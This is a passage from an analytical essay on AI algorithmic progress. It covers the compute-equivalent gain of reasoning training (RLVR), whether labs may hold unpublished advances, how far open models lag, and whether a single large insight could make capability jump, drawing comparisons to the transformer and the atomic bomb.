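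But the method forces the two lines to meet, so it can only approximate a sudden jump by starting the steeper line earlier. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and doesn't require them to meet at any particular time. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in about February 2024. A jump in September is therefore compatible with an estimated change in April.

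Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to data up to a certain date and tested how well the curve predicted the performance of later models, mainly over the next six months. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models.

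On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, reasoning models were at 137.3 on the newer lines and non-reasoning models were at about 132.6. That is a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. It is smaller than o1-mini's 6.6 points because non-reasoning models were improving too, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 in October. After the jump, reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. If both lines are extended to June 2026, they are about 18 points apart. The jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, and the faster improvement afterwards accounts for the rest.

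That calculation assumes non-reasoning models would have kept improving at 6 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models ends in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. Developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the steeper trend can't be credited to a single change.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where RLVR works best because answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

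### What was the step worth in compute?

Ho and Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement in test scores. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, used it to find the compute that would match o1's score, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which they believe o1 was built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9x. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, their central estimate was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x.

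The estimate could be too low, because the larger GPT models also had better methods. The curve attributes all of their improvement to compute, which makes compute look more effective than it is. The estimate could also be too high if test questions leaked into the training data. The gain applies only to some tasks. About 10% of the tests Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

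Ho and Berg think the gain from reasoning models is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That is reasonable if each gain is measured when the method first appeared, since the transformer's gain over single translation networks in 2017 was at least about 2.9x to 6.5x. But 10x is far below the 352x that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for the transformer at 2023 compute budgets.

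Suppose we add 10x for RLVR to their account, and the 12x for better data from Patel and Han's experiment. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer would supply 45% of the total, RLVR 18%, Chinchilla rebalancing 10%, and data and smaller changes the remaining 27%. These figures are rough because they mix loss with test scores, but they would make RLVR the second-largest single change.

#### Training or longer answers?

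The improvement comes partly from training and partly from letting the model write more. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They compared the older model with the newer one without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking.

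However, even without extended thinking, the newer model's answers were two to three times as long as the older model's. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this by plotting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the length of its answers on a logarithmic scale. The scores lay close to a straight line, which Ord used to estimate how well the newer model would do with answers as short as the older model's. He counted only the difference between that estimate and the older model's score as the effect of training.

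| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction is clearly better than the even split, though it covers only one pair of models. The straight line also can't hold everywhere, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. When Ord used curves that stay within those limits, training still accounted for the smaller part.

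But training may deserve more than a small part of the credit. As Ord says, it also taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and there is no reason to think the older model could have done so. His figures are more useful for working out costs, because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

The extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions can cancel what they save in training. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, and answering users' questions over its lifetime takes another 100. Without reasoning, a 10x gain would require 1,000 units of training. The resulting model would be about 3.2 times larger, so the same answers would take about 320 units, for a total of 1,320. A reasoning model still takes about 100 units to train. If all its answers are 20 times as long, they take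 2,000 units, for a total of 2,100. If only one answer in ten is that long, the total is 390. Whether RLVR saves compute overall depends on how often people need long answers.

Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted less disruption. It described these models as continuous with earlier innovations, most of which had not caused a large shift in compute from developing models to serving users.

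### A new paradigm or old ideas?

Ho and Berg describe reasoning models as more of a general paradigm shift than earlier post-training improvements, which often helped with only a few tasks. Amodei also discusses reasoning training separately from the steady stream of compute-saving changes. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists RLVR among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. One reader objected that its benefit can be measured this way, since a smaller model with RLVR can match a larger one without it. That is true on a particular test, but Ho and Berg acknowledge that a very large gain may be purely hypothetical, because there may not be enough text to train the larger model.

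On another reading, RLVR combined old ideas that began to work once base models were good enough. AlphaGo Zero had learned from automatically scored games in 2017, and chains of thought were already familiar from prompting. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, RLVR was almost useless for a model that succeeded 0.01% of the time but practical for one that succeeded 10% of the time. Years of gradual improvement in pretraining could therefore make an old method suddenly useful. Several developers would have reached that point at about the same time, which is consistent with rivals releasing their own reasoning models within months.

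The two readings are compatible. RLVR was a large step in its effect on mathematics and programming, but its origins look more like a new application than a deep insight. The readings do suggest different futures, though. The steeper trend could last for many years if RLVR opened a new way to turn compute into capability. If RLVR mainly released ability that pretraining had already built, the trend should flatten once developers have exploited that ability.

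One reason to expect some flattening is that reinforcement learning initially used very little compute compared with pretraining, so early increases added little to the total. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. A hundredfold increase roughly doubles the total, and after that, scaling up reinforcement learning takes about as much compute as scaling up pretraining. One of Ord's readers therefore called the expansion of RLVR in 2025 to 2027 more of a one-time boost than a second lasting trend. Epoch AI's record scores showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was slightly above the fitted line. But the index doesn't show how much of the rise came from RLVR, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

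### Does the gain grow with compute?

Nobody has measured how RLVR's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale, although Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, because RLVR works badly or not at all on models that rarely succeed. Several studies also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones, and that without enough scale, RLVR fails to teach varied enough behaviour. These findings are good evidence for a threshold in scale, but weaker evidence that the gain keeps growing in models far above it. Forethought considers the question unsettled.

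"Scale" can also mean either the compute used to pretrain the base model or the compute used for RLVR. A larger base model might benefit more from the same amount of reinforcement learning, while each extra unit of reinforcement learning improves the model less than the last. Ord points out that outsiders can't determine how much extra reinforcement learning helps by comparing successive public models, because newer ones also include other improvements.

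A proper test would train base models of several sizes with one recipe, give each the same RLVR, and compare scores at equal answer lengths. The result would still depend on the data and training choices made before RLVR. Forethought adds that RLVR probably matters most for tasks unlike those used in training, and it knows of no clear, publicly proposed way to measure how well a model does on such tasks.

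## Could a laboratory hold a large unpublished advance?

OpenAI must have had a working version of RLVR before it released o1-preview in September 2024. So for a while the company probably held the largest single advance since 2023, and no outside account of progress could have included it. If developers are holding similar advances today, published estimates give too little weight to large steps.

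### What the public record leaves out

The leading developers say little about how they build their models. When Amodei compared his company's costs with DeepSeek's in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, he said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include no training compute figures for GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers who want to test individual innovations therefore have to use published ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

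The gains of 1.2x to 10x that Josephson quoted also come from Amodei's essay, in which Amodei guessed that such gains together amount to about 4x a year. At that rate, a 1.2x gain equals less than two months of progress and a 2x gain equals six months. A 10x gain equals 20 months, so a company that missed one that large could fall far behind.

He did not say how often the 10x gains occur or whether several companies tend to find the same ones. He was also arguing for export controls on chips, and it helped his case if DeepSeek's savings were nothing unusual.

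A developer has more reason to hide a 10x idea than a 1.2x one, so the public record may overrepresent small changes. But developers also have little reason to write up hundreds of minor adjustments. Suppose undisclosed methods multiplied the total that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 by another 10x. If that gain came from a single idea, that idea and the transformer would together account for 78% of the new total on a logarithmic scale. If it came from about thirteen changes of 1.2x each, the share of small changes would rise from 12% to 31%. Secrecy therefore makes either answer less certain, without clearly favouring one.

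### Comparing developers at equal compute

If a developer has much better methods than its rivals, its models should score higher than others trained with the same compute at the same time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted the formula

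ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

where y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a lasting advantage of one company. The model term is whatever remains. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power converts it to a compute factor. Shared progress, for example, raised the left-hand side by 0.69 between the first and last periods, which is equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

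Developers differed a great deal. The table compares six of them with a group of small developers. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they do not include the uncertainty in the 0.79.

| Developer | Estimated efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61x | 37x to 99x |
| xAI | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
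| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

The largest advantage is therefore Microsoft's lead over small developers, not one frontier laboratory's lead over another. The estimates are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the companies most likely to have valuable secrets. These data are consistent with OpenAI having either a tenfold secret advantage or none.

The developer term also mixes methods with data. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and the use of larger "teacher" models as part of what they call secret sauce. According to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models as one example of the power of synthetic data. The formula leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model, so developers that rely on one look more efficient than they are.

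#### How much did compute explain?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 on the formula's scale. Added compute alone would have raised it by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the change of developer by 0.3. The model term lowered it by 1.3, meaning GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected from its estimated compute.

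That estimate is probably too high. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's guesses about the model's size and data, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model, is an eighth of that. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, and about half of the unexplained shortfall disappears.

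When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the guessed figures, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and they again found that compute mattered most. But their compute for DeepSeek-V3, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 19 times Epoch AI's figure. The model has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so they seem to have counted all of its parameters instead of only those in use. This counts the compute that mixture of experts saves as compute used. With Epoch AI's figure and the same formula, compute explains only about a quarter of the rise from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, instead of four-fifths. The quarter is only a rough indication, because correcting every model counted this way would also change the formula.

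The analysis could also miss a secret that a developer discovered partway through the period, because the developer term stays constant over time. The benefit would appear in the model term instead. Even after accounting for the developer and the date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, and 186 times as efficiently on a mathematics test. Some of that spread may come from new methods, but it also includes errors in the compute figures and the effects of training aimed at particular subjects.

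An unpublished advance that helps more at larger scale would be even harder to detect. Mertens and colleagues found no clear change in the effect of compute over time, but they had too few models to check this for each company.

They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data did not include the compute those models use to answer questions. When they added these models back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute, but compute was still the largest factor. The main analysis therefore excludes the best recent example of an advance that one company had before the others.

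### How quickly others catch up

The time rivals take to match a new model is indirect evidence about secret advances. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply read how the model worked through a problem.

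Amodei expected the speed to last only until companies spent more on this kind of training. They had spent very little so far, so anyone with a strong base model could make large gains cheaply. R1 was also less useful than its scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but matching a rival on tests is clearly easier than replacing its product. They think newer open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

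Epoch AI has measured the delay more systematically using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose developers usually publish more about their methods. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long it had been since the best model overall was no better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

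The four-month estimate is generous to open models. Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If an open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That beat GPT-5's 150.0 but not the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Open models were also 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

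Open models lag by a similar or longer time on other tests. They were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, as Amodei expected.

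All of these delays could occur without a large unpublished advance. Progress of 4x a year amounts to 1.6x in four months and 2.5x in eight, and a developer could get either gain from a few small changes or from extra compute.

The companies with the most compute are a better comparison, because a gap between them is less likely to come from spending. In Epoch AI's data from late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1, a spread of about four months of progress. If one of these companies had put a 10x idea into its released model and the rest had nothing comparable, that model should have been much further ahead. However, several companies could each have a different secret of similar value.

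### Copying the results without the method

In June 2026 Patel argued, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that labs that are behind catch up easily because better data drives most of the progress. Anyone with access to a public model can collect its answers and train on them. Rivals can't extract the model's architecture or training settings this way, so if those mattered most, catching up should be harder than it is.

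But companies can find methods for themselves. Amodei expected US companies to match DeepSeek's savings soon, because they were already cutting costs at the usual rate, not because they would copy its work. If two companies discover the same method independently, neither will get far ahead of the other, however important the method is.

Copying can also hide an important method. Suppose a leading laboratory has a secret method that cuts the compute needed to train a model tenfold, and it trains a model with 100 units of compute. A rival without the method would need 1,000 units to match that model, but it can do so with 50 by training on the model's answers. The rival then looks unusually efficient and close behind the leader. But it would have nothing to copy if it tried to build a better model than the leader's, and would still need ten times as much compute as the leader would.

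Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates. If OpenAI had a large advantage in method, we would expect a rival to need more compute than GPT-5 to get this close. The comparison would be good evidence against a large unpublished advance in GPT-5 if Kimi's developer had not learned from other companies' models. But outsiders can't easily check that, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

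#### When scores converge

Tests with a maximum score can also make rivals look closer than they are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that even when a leading developer's compute grows exponentially faster than another's, the gap between them on any measure with an upper limit eventually shrinks to zero, because both scores approach that limit.

Whether a lead appears to shrink depends on how one expresses the score. If one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and another 99%, the gap is 9 percentage points. If they later reach 99% and 99.9%, the gap is only 0.9 points, although the leader still makes a tenth as many errors. That difference may not matter to a customer who needs someone to check every answer anyway, but it matters a great deal to one who wants a model to finish a long task alone. A secret method has the same effect on scores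 as extra compute, so the lasting advantage it gives could stop showing up in test scores and still matter in practice.

This objection applies less to Epoch AI's index, which has no fixed maximum. Fogelson and colleagues note that capability on this scale rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. But open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and Epoch AI says its estimate may therefore understate the gap.

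### Models that the public cannot use

Epoch AI gives a second reason why the gap may be larger than four months. It can score only models with enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It dates o3's publication to December 2024, but OpenAI released the version in the index only in April 2025. It lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which dates from May 2026, as unreleased and without a score.

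The clearest recent case is from October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Anyone who judged the company only by its products would have underestimated what it could do.

That is good evidence of an unreleased capability but weak evidence of an unpublished idea. The model could use a new method, or it could be larger than its predecessors, spend more computation on each problem or have had more training on proofs. Readers can't tell which from the finished manuscripts. RLVR also already works well in mathematics, so unusually fast progress there doesn't require another discovery as big as RLVR.

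Delays before release lengthen a lead. If a company uses a model privately for four months and rivals take another four months after its release to match it, the company's lead is eight months. The lag between public releases includes only the last four.

### How would anyone notice?

A company could hold a large secret advance and still keep spending heavily on chips. Amodei says that companies put the savings from better methods into more capable models and often spend more on training as a result. A gain therefore tends to appear as a better model at the same cost.

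Prices are a little more informative, because methods that save compute in training usually also make a model cheaper to run. But prices already fall quickly. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost every test, at about a tenth of the price. A similar drop within two or three months, without new hardware, would be much more suspicious, though the company might still be selling at a loss.

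A lead would be stronger evidence if it persisted on private tests while rivals had similar amounts of compute and released new models. A lead that grew as all the companies scaled up would be more convincing still, because outsiders would see that pattern if one company had a steeper scaling law. An auditor with access to training records could settle the question directly by comparing what each company's recipe achieves with the same compute and data.

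How long a secret lasts depends partly on whether customers can see its effects. Rivals could tell from reasoning models that a new kind of training worked and on which problems. A better optimizer produces only a somewhat better model, which competitors may credit to data or scale. Companies can still lose such a secret when employees move to a rival.

How long a discovery stays exclusive also depends on how many rivals could find the same idea. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of doing so in any month. With five rivals, the discoverer has a 21% chance of still being the only one with the idea after six months and a 5% chance after a year. With one rival, the chance after a year is 54%.

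An idea whose advantage grows with compute could stay secret the longest. In Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, the transformer was no better than the LSTM at about 10¹³ FLOP, so a researcher who tested both at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. If a future idea shows its value only in runs that only a few companies can afford, academics and small developers are unlikely to find it first, however many of them are looking.

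## Would a large insight make AI capability jump?

A secret idea matters most if it would make AI capability rise suddenly. The argument that a large insight would do so has five premises:

1. Researchers have yet to find at least one large insight.
2. It gives most of its gain as soon as somebody uses it.
3. The gain comes on top of what the best systems can already do.
4. The developer that finds it keeps it long enough to get ahead.
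5. Capability rises steeply when methods improve.

The fourth premise affects who benefits, but a jump can happen without it. If every large developer adopted the same idea in the same month, capability would still jump, though nobody would gain a lead. Grace (2015) notes that some observers expect a massive jump because software seems open to groundbreaking insights and because nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm.

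### What size of gain would count as a jump?

The size of a gain is easier to judge as an amount of time. If methods normally improve 3x a year, a 10x insight is equivalent to log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1 years of progress in methods. But developers also raise capability by adding compute. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the two together grow 12.3x a year, and the same insight is equivalent to less than a year of overall progress.

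| Gain from the insight | Years, if methods improve 3x a year | Years, if methods improve 10x a year | Years, at 3x plus 4.1x from compute | Years, at 10x plus 4.1x from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100x | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000x | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

There is no standard threshold for a jump. One AI safety researcher proposes at least two years of overall progress at once, which he equates with a gain of perhaps 400x. That is reasonable, since it falls between the two-year gains in the last two columns, about 150x and 1,700x. On Epoch AI's index, two years of progress at the recent pace is 28 points, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A 28-point rise within about six months would clearly be a jump.

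By this standard, RLVR was a large step but not a jump. Its gain of roughly 10x equals 7 to 11 months of overall progress, which is consistent with reasoning models being nine months of progress ahead of the older trend. The transformer didn't produce a jump when it appeared either. If its gains over the best single translation networks of 2017 were close to the minimum estimates of 2.9x and 6.5x, they equaled 5 to 9 months of progress at the slower of the two overall rates.

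No known insight about language models has, when it first appeared, given a gain of anywhere near 150x over the best existing systems. Go may be an exception, though DeepMind also sharply increased its effort there. A common rule of thumb gives an event that has not happened in fourteen years a one in sixteen chance, or about 6%, of happening in the next year. The rule tends to overstate the chance of events that may be impossible, but far more people are looking for such an insight now than in 2012.

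### How steeply does capability respond?

Loss falls slowly as the gain grows. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern transformer, a 100x gain removes about 35% of the reducible loss.

Human ability provides a rougher but more meaningful scale. The researcher who proposed the 400x threshold estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves a language model by about one standard deviation of human ability. An insight equivalent to a 100x increase in effective compute would then take a system from the level of the median person to about the 98th percentile, which is a big improvement but a level many people already reach.

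The same researcher estimates that in AlphaGo Zero's training, tenfold more compute raised playing skill by two to four standard deviations among Go players. At that rate, a 100x gain would take a program from the level of the median player to that of the world's best or far beyond. He can imagine general AI systems improving about as steeply around human level, but considers it unlikely. Whether a given insight causes a jump may therefore depend on how capable the best systems are when somebody finds it.

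### Why large insights usually arrive gradually

Nearly all technologies combine many smaller innovations and work to some extent without a few of them, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. If people can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and then rifles followed.

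The essay allows for two exceptions. Some technologies can't work until every part is in place, and some fields attract so little effort that a few people can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Like Christiano, the essay attributes the sudden arrival of aeroplanes mostly to how little effort had gone into the field. That explanation is hard to apply to AI today, at least for the field as a whole.

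A new approach also tends to start behind the old one, as Christiano argued. Suppose it initially needs 100 times as much compute as current methods for the same result, but improves 10x a year while they improve 3x. It catches up after nearly four years. Progress in the best available methods then accelerates sharply, from 3x to 10x a year, but anyone who had followed the new approach could have predicted this.

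Even when a new approach is already better than its predecessor, some of the tuning developers did for the old one may not carry over. If the new approach's core is 10x better, but developers can't carry over small changes worth 3x in total, the first version is only 3.3x better. Developers recover the remaining 3x as they learn how to use the new approach.

Adoption takes time too. The Muon optimizer set its first speedrun record in October 2024, but Kimi K2, which uses Muon and is much larger than the speedrun models, came out in July 2025. Its developers first had to deal with an instability that had not been a problem in the small runs. When the gains from an idea grow with compute, they arrive as developers buy or build more of it. Rivals who copy the idea early can also help improve it before it reaches its full value.

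These delays spread a gain out without making it smaller. A 100x insight that takes five years to reach its full value would multiply each year's overall progress by about 2.5, raising it from 12.3x to about 31x. That would be dramatic, but it would leave people some time to notice and respond.

### From the transformer to GPT-3

The transformer went through several of these delays. Google's researchers published it in June 2017 as a translation system. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which had 117 million parameters and needed further training for each task. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without that training, and GPT-3 could learn many from a few examples in the prompt.

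The last column of the table shows how much an early transformer's advantage over an LSTM has grown since 2017, not the advantage itself. It uses the lines Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the two models.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Advantage over an LSTM, relative to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller original transformer | June 2017 | 65 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1x |
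| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ | about 6x |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 40x |

The advantage thus grew about 3.5x a year for three years. The figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. They also assume that model size and data are well balanced, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. But the transformer's advantage evidently built up only with a large increase in compute.

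Developers also changed the transformer's design over time. GPT-2, for instance, put normalization before each main operation. Google, which invented the transformer, published what others needed to use it, and OpenAI built the best-known early language models with it.

GPT-3 surprised many people, and capability rose quickly between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But OpenAI used more than 300 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, only about sixteen months later. A sudden increase in spending can raise capability quickly without any new insight, so a jump in capability would not by itself show that somebody had found one.

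### What if the compute is already there?

Researchers discovered the transformer in 2017 but had to wait for the compute that made it so valuable. If they had discovered it later, that compute would already have been available. Forethought points out that an idea worth 3x today might be worth 100x if it were first discovered years from now, when much more compute is available.

Suppose nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023. The fitted lines imply that a developer with the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for that year could have gained as much as 1,309x by switching from LSTMs. That is nearly three years of overall progress at 12.3x a year. Most of it could have arrived with the first well-trained model, so on these assumptions a late transformer would have caused a jump in capability.

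The Chinchilla rebalancing was a smaller discovery of this kind, because budgets had kept growing while developers followed the old advice. But even a developer with 2 × 10²³ FLOP could gain only about 9x from it, which is less than a year of overall progress and well short of a jump.

A good objection to the example of the late transformer is that an idea whose gain grows with compute also becomes easier to find as compute grows. Forethought imagines a badly built transformer in a world that still had only LSTMs in 2026. It might be only 100x better than LSTMs instead of 1,000x, but anyone who tested it would notice the difference. Somebody would therefore probably have found the transformer well before its gain became so large.

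The fitted lines suggest that an idea like the transformer would have to go undiscovered for about ten years to produce a sudden 100x gain. Its advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so going from no advantage to 100x takes about a millionfold increase, and compute is growing 4.1x a year. Researchers would have to miss the idea while its advantage grew to 2x, then 5x, then 20x. An idea whose advantage grew much faster with compute could reach 100x sooner, and one that nobody could test without a lot of compute might go undiscovered for longer.

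Without the transformer, developers might also have had less reason to build such large computing clusters, because extra compute improved LSTMs more slowly. This weakens the 2023 example, but it doesn't rule out a future jump, because the data centres now exist and a developer could use them for a quite different method if one appeared. A late discovery is therefore a more plausible cause of a jump today than it was in 2017.

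### When a small part completes a system

The last step before a jump in capability can be small. *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a "secret sauce", a major breakthrough that supplies most of a system's power, from a missing gear, a last part that may be minor but that the rest needs in order to work well. In a broader version of the argument, the last part matters only because it takes the system past a threshold of usefulness. For example, an AI with an IQ of 30 might be no help in AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 could automate some of it.

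Some AI systems fail completely without one particular part. Hernandez and Brown's ShuffleNet, for example, learned nothing without batch normalization. A team that had designed everything else first would have gone from failure to success with this one modest addition. But it would have made little difference to the field, because other networks already worked almost as well. Adding a missing part causes a jump at the frontier only if no alternative gets close without it.

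Wei Dai argues that John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, so small changes could have large effects on intelligence. If so, a small project might find the few design tweaks that would improve AI by a comparable amount. But geneticists have found that inherited differences in intelligence involve thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Von Neumann may have had many small advantages, in which case his example doesn't show that a few tweaks would be enough.

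Evolution is also a poor model for a missing gear, a last part without which a machine is useless. Yudkowsky, who has sometimes seemed to expect one in AI, conceded that evolution can't literally add such a part, because every ancestor had to function. But engineers can spend years on a design that does nothing until they finish it.

#### The first atomic bombs

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, recounts that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight. Five years later the best one was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates the first nuclear weapons with about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

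A pile of uranium does very little until it reaches a critical mass, after which a chain reaction runs much faster than people can respond. Grace argues that this threshold is largely separate from the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but they released chemical energy. Nuclear energy is vastly more concentrated, and no natural energy source falls between the two.

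Her strongest evidence is that physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if they had been able to build weak bombs at once and improve them steadily, explosives would have advanced by about a thousand years' worth of normal progress every year. The threshold can therefore explain only a tiny part of the jump. Most of it came from one powerful discovery, so the bomb is better evidence for a secret sauce than for a missing gear.

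The threshold helps explain why a poor version did not come first. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano considers the case for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, partly because nobody can make a nuclear bomb cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable. By contrast, a developer with a tenth of the compute can still train a language model that is only somewhat worse.

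There is also no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, another early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs, according to AI Impacts. TNT cost about $10,000 a ton. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. Compute-equivalent gain similarly measures savings in compute, so an AI system could do something entirely new and still show little or no gain on what older systems could already do.

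Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for a decisive advantage, but that a two-year lead would not have been. The United States led by just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Commenters doubted that even this was enough, because the country had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948 and slow aircraft to carry them. One added that software is different because copying a finished program is trivial. That could make each month of a lead in AI worth more, although a developer also needs chips to run the copies, and a thief can copy the program just as easily.

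### Byrnes's case for a sudden rise

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, by which he means much better and faster than humans at figuring out essentially anything. He expects a different method, closer to the way the brain learns, to reach superintelligence with very little compute and very little further research. The rise would be sudden even if AI systems played no part in improving themselves.

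Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and, like Yudkowsky, he stresses how little evolution changed it after humans and chimpanzees separated. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered.

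Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch to human level. That would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. The largest known run that year took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹, which is 200,000 times less than the largest current runs. A 200,000x gain equals nearly five years of overall progress at 12.3x a year. Byrnes's view implies that even this figure is too low, because he thinks no amount of compute would let a language model do the same things.

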